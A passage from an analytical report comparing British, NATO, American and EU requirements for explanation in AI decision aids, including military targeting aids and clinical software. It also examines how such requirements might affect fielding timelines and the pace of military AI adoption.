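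JSP 936 covers rule-based aids much more clearly. Its diagram of AI techniques includes expert systems and fuzzy logic, and its examples include decision support for developing courses of action. All Ministry of Defence staff must apply the policy throughout a system's life. But the ministry describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if it assesses and manages the additional risk. Teams should align AI already in use with the policy as far as possible.

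The British policy also requires teams to halt development or deployment if an AI system presents unacceptable ethical risks, for example if it is causing severe harm. An inadequate explanation might contribute to such a risk, but it does not automatically trigger this rule.

The policies also differ in how settled they were in October 2026:

- **Britain.** In a 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence called the first part of JSP 936 its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The ministry has promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version is due by November 2026.
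- **NATO.** A later strategy from NATO restates the principles but also urges the alliance to use new AI technologies "as soon as possible". The principles are a political commitment and set no penalty for a supplier. NATO has a review board to help put them into practice, and according to JSP 936 it is developing a certification standard.
- **United States.** President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text, so the requirements of 2023 may already have changed.

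One aim of the American update is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision could endanger American and allied personnel, particularly if it compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked what the Pentagon was doing to reduce the risks. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the president's memorandum also requires annual reviews of the directive and makes commanders at every level personally accountable for certain obligations, including preventing unauthorized surveillance.

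The update could also change which decision aids the directive covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. If a new definition began or stopped counting a target-ranking aid as a weapon, its designers could gain or lose a requirement for explanation even though the software had not changed.

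The January strategy remains relevant whatever happens to the directive. It orders the Pentagon's chief AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy's instructions, though it does not name or repeal the five AI principles. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Because the directive and the AI principles are departmental policy, the board can apparently waive their requirements for explanation.

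### No policy sets a test for explanations

None of these policies sets a test that an explanation must pass. Directive 3000.09 tells officials to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI principles but does not contain them. JSP 936 comes closest because it obliges project teams to identify what users need and to set related requirements, with criteria for accepting the finished system. A team could write a test of explanations at that stage, but the policy does not specify what the test should measure or what score would pass.

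A useful test would measure operators' decisions. For an aid like the one for Track 17, it might require trained operators to reject a higher share of wrong recommendations with explanations than without them, while accepting right recommendations at least as often and answering within a set time. Asking operators how satisfied they were with an explanation would cost less, but the experiments on trust and reliance show why they could report high satisfaction and still make worse decisions.

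Suppose the designers expect explanations to raise the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject from 50 to 65 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, such a test would need about 170 judgements of wrong advice in each group, one with explanations and one without. If the aid is wrong once in ten cases, each group would have to judge about 1,700 cases, unless the testers plant extra errors. With ten planted errors per operator, 17 operators in each group would supply enough judgements, but one operator's answers tend to resemble each other, so a real trial would need more people. The Navy's main test of its TADMUS displays used eight teams.

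Without such a test, a developer can meet a requirement but fail to achieve its purpose. For example, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* quotes the transparency rule in a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The rule requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The instruction covers the use of AI to write software, not decision aids. These records could help an investigator trace a fault, but an operator could not learn from them why a program had made a recommendation.

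### The American exemption for clinical software

A civilian rule in the United States rewards explanation more directly. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device and so does not need to go through device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from other sensors.
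2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables them to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on those recommendations.

Rule-based aids have an advantage under the fourth condition. A program like MYCIN can show the facts about the patient, the rule it applied and the published guideline behind the rule. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic in plain language, along with its data and validation results. It also recommends pointing out missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. In the Track 17 example, this would mean telling the operator that the receiver might have failed, which is more than an ordinary trace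 provides.

The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, even if the clinician could review the basis for it. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A developer who can explain the advice therefore has more freedom to give a single recommendation. The guidance describes the agency's thinking and does not bind developers or the courts.

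Software that analyses a scan fails the first condition for exemption, however well it explains its conclusions. The FDA also denies the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, because a clinician in a hurry has little time to consider other information. An aid for Track 17 is not medical software, but by analogy it would fail on both grounds, because it uses radar signals and the operator has about five minutes. American medical regulation therefore gives explanation the least weight in the conditions under which many military operators work.

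The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation and on how the developer intends them to use it. It does not require a test of what clinicians actually do, and a clinician who can review the reasons may still accept bad advice without reading them.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also design the systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and override their output. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

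The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask for the main elements of the decision and the part the system played in it. An explanation facility, by contrast, serves the person making the decision. A rejected applicant may want to know how to challenge the result, while the official deciding the application needs to know whether the system's advice is right before acting on it.

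The EU AI Act covers some rule-based decision aids. Under its recitals, systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge are AI, but systems that only execute operations automatically under rules written entirely by people are not. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition list early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI. A program that chains rules to reach a diagnosis is therefore likely to count, while a simple alert might not. The Act's explanation requirements apply to an AI program only if its use or product type makes it high-risk.

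The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses, such as hiring and access to public benefits, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). One of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay was that technical standards were not ready. Developers had a general duty to make systems transparent but lacked agreed standards for demonstrating that they had done so. They could continue to sell systems during the delay.

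The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A navy's aid for identifying aircraft would be exempt even if it were entirely opaque. If a civil authority used the same program for another purpose, the Act could apply to that use. A company that sells to both military and civil customers might choose to build a single version with an explanation facility, and military users could then receive a feature that no defence policy had required.

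### How a requirement changes the date

A requirement for explanation adds work, since designers may have to write justifications for the rules, build displays, and test both with operators. The requirement delays fielding only if an acceptable explanation is ready after every other condition for fielding has been met, and the delay is the time between the two.

The numbers in the table are invented. They are months since the start of a project to field an aid like the one for Track 17.

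| Case | All other conditions met | Explanation accepted | Fielding without the requirement | Fielding with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors are late | 26 | 12 | 26 | 26 | None |
| The explanation is late | 26 | 32 | 26 | 32 | 6 months |
| The explanation is late, but officials waive the requirement at month 28 | 26 | Waived at 28 | 26 | 28 | 2 months |

In the first case, work on the explanation could take 14 months longer than planned without delaying fielding. In the second, every further month of that work delays fielding by a month.

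The calculation assumes that the work on explanation does not delay other work. If the same programmers have to write the explanations and correct the rules, a requirement could delay the rules and move *T* as well. A requirement could also speed up the rules, because experts who have to justify each rule may find mistakes sooner. An expert asked to justify the 40-mile limit in Rule 2 might notice that it ignores speed and correct it before a trial at sea revealed the problem.

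An exemption from device review can make a decision aid with explanations available earlier than one without them. Suppose a company's clinical aid is ready at month 14 except for the explanation, which takes until month 16, and a full device review would last until month 24. If the explanation qualifies the aid for the FDA exemption, hospitals can have it at month 16 instead of month 24. This applies only to software that meets the exemption's other three conditions.

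A requirement for explanations can also change what designers build. Suppose a learned model could be ready at month 18, but acceptable explanations of it would take until month 34. Experts would need until month 24 to write and test a rule-based aid, and its explanations would be ready well before then. A navy that must have explanations would field the rule-based aid at month 24, six months later than it could have fielded the unexplained model. The project's records would show experts working on rules until month 24, and explanation might not be listed in them as a cause of delay.

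Parts of JSP 936 favour rule-based systems. Where designers can break a requirement down directly into detailed software requirements, they should document and trace it as they would for ordinary software. Where a system has to learn the required behaviour, they must show that the training method and data together achieve what the requirement intended. Rules usually fit the first, simpler procedure. If a component carries major risk or worse, teams should also record why they chose AI over existing technology, partly because AI can be opaque. But the policy counts expert systems as AI, so rule-based aids are not fully exempt from these documentation requirements.

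The Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for contracts that let it deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A two-month trial of a model's explanations could not finish in that time, and its results might not apply to the next model. After an update to a rule-based aid, a test team can compare the old and new rules and concentrate on the recommendations that changed.

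Complying with explanation requirements also costs money. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) include the remark that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must cover training, skills and technical assurance. Britain's Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon calls an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it. Such guidance can shorten the work because suppliers no longer have to guess what evidence a customer will accept.

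### Forecasts of slow adoption and the evidence of fast fielding

Armed forces have been buying AI quickly, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts of slow military adoption, such as Druce's in 2025. In April 2025, NATO's military headquarters announced that it had acquired a version of the Maven Smart System only six months after setting out its requirements. NATO had adopted its explainability principle more than three years earlier, and whatever it did to satisfy that principle did not prevent this purchase from being one of its fastest.

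The American strategy of January 2026 treats speed as an aim in itself. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises for contractors the strategy and two other memoranda issued the same day. The strategy sets out seven projects and calls for the future users of each to demonstrate it within six months. One project is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another gives commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel.

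Officials organised the War Department to move quickly on AI. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (Lopez) describes a group under Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, that was to clear obstacles to AI development. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) mentions plans to put Grok, a commercial language model, on classified and unclassified networks. Such models lack the stored chain of rules that makes a trace explanation easy to produce.

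*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of the American doctrine on choosing targets, which officials approved in April 2026. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In June, the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

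Some of this evidence is orders and plans, which do not prove that systems reached operators on time or worked. Maven's wide deployment is firmer evidence of fielding. But even widespread use would be a poor measure of trust under the new strategy. The Pentagon intends to base future funding mainly on how much people use its AI systems and how those systems affect missions, so units may have a reason to use an aid that their operators doubt.

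Forecasts of slow adoption may still prove right for some uses. A commander might accept an unexplained summary of intelligence but require reasons before letting a system start an engagement. The revised doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines. Serious accidents could also lead officials to restore requirements they had relaxed. These possibilities make the pace of adoption uncertain, but they do not show that explanation will determine it.

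### No known procurement record of a delay

There appears to be no public procurement record of officials delaying or refusing to field a military decision aid because it could not explain its conclusions. Such a record would be the most direct evidence that the need for explanation determines when these aids are adopted.

A Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 aims to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the official announcement carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lists four barriers that had delayed these systems: approval to operate them on military networks and elsewhere, access to radio frequencies, weapons-safety reviews and legal reviews. Explanation is not among them, although it could have come up in a safety or legal review. For that reason, and because many counter-drone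 systems are sensors or weapons, the memorandum is only weak evidence about decision aids.

A public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic concerned what the military could use the company's models for, rather than requirements for explanation. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States.

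The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no such delay has occurred. Many procurement files are secret, and a team may drop an opaque design long before anyone asks to field it. Officials may also record an inadequate explanation as a different problem, such as a failed usability test or an unfinished safety case.

Future records may be more informative about counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request to use such a system must now send a signed explanation to a joint task force. The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. If officials ever refuse one of these systems because its operators cannot understand its advice, the signed explanation should give that reason.
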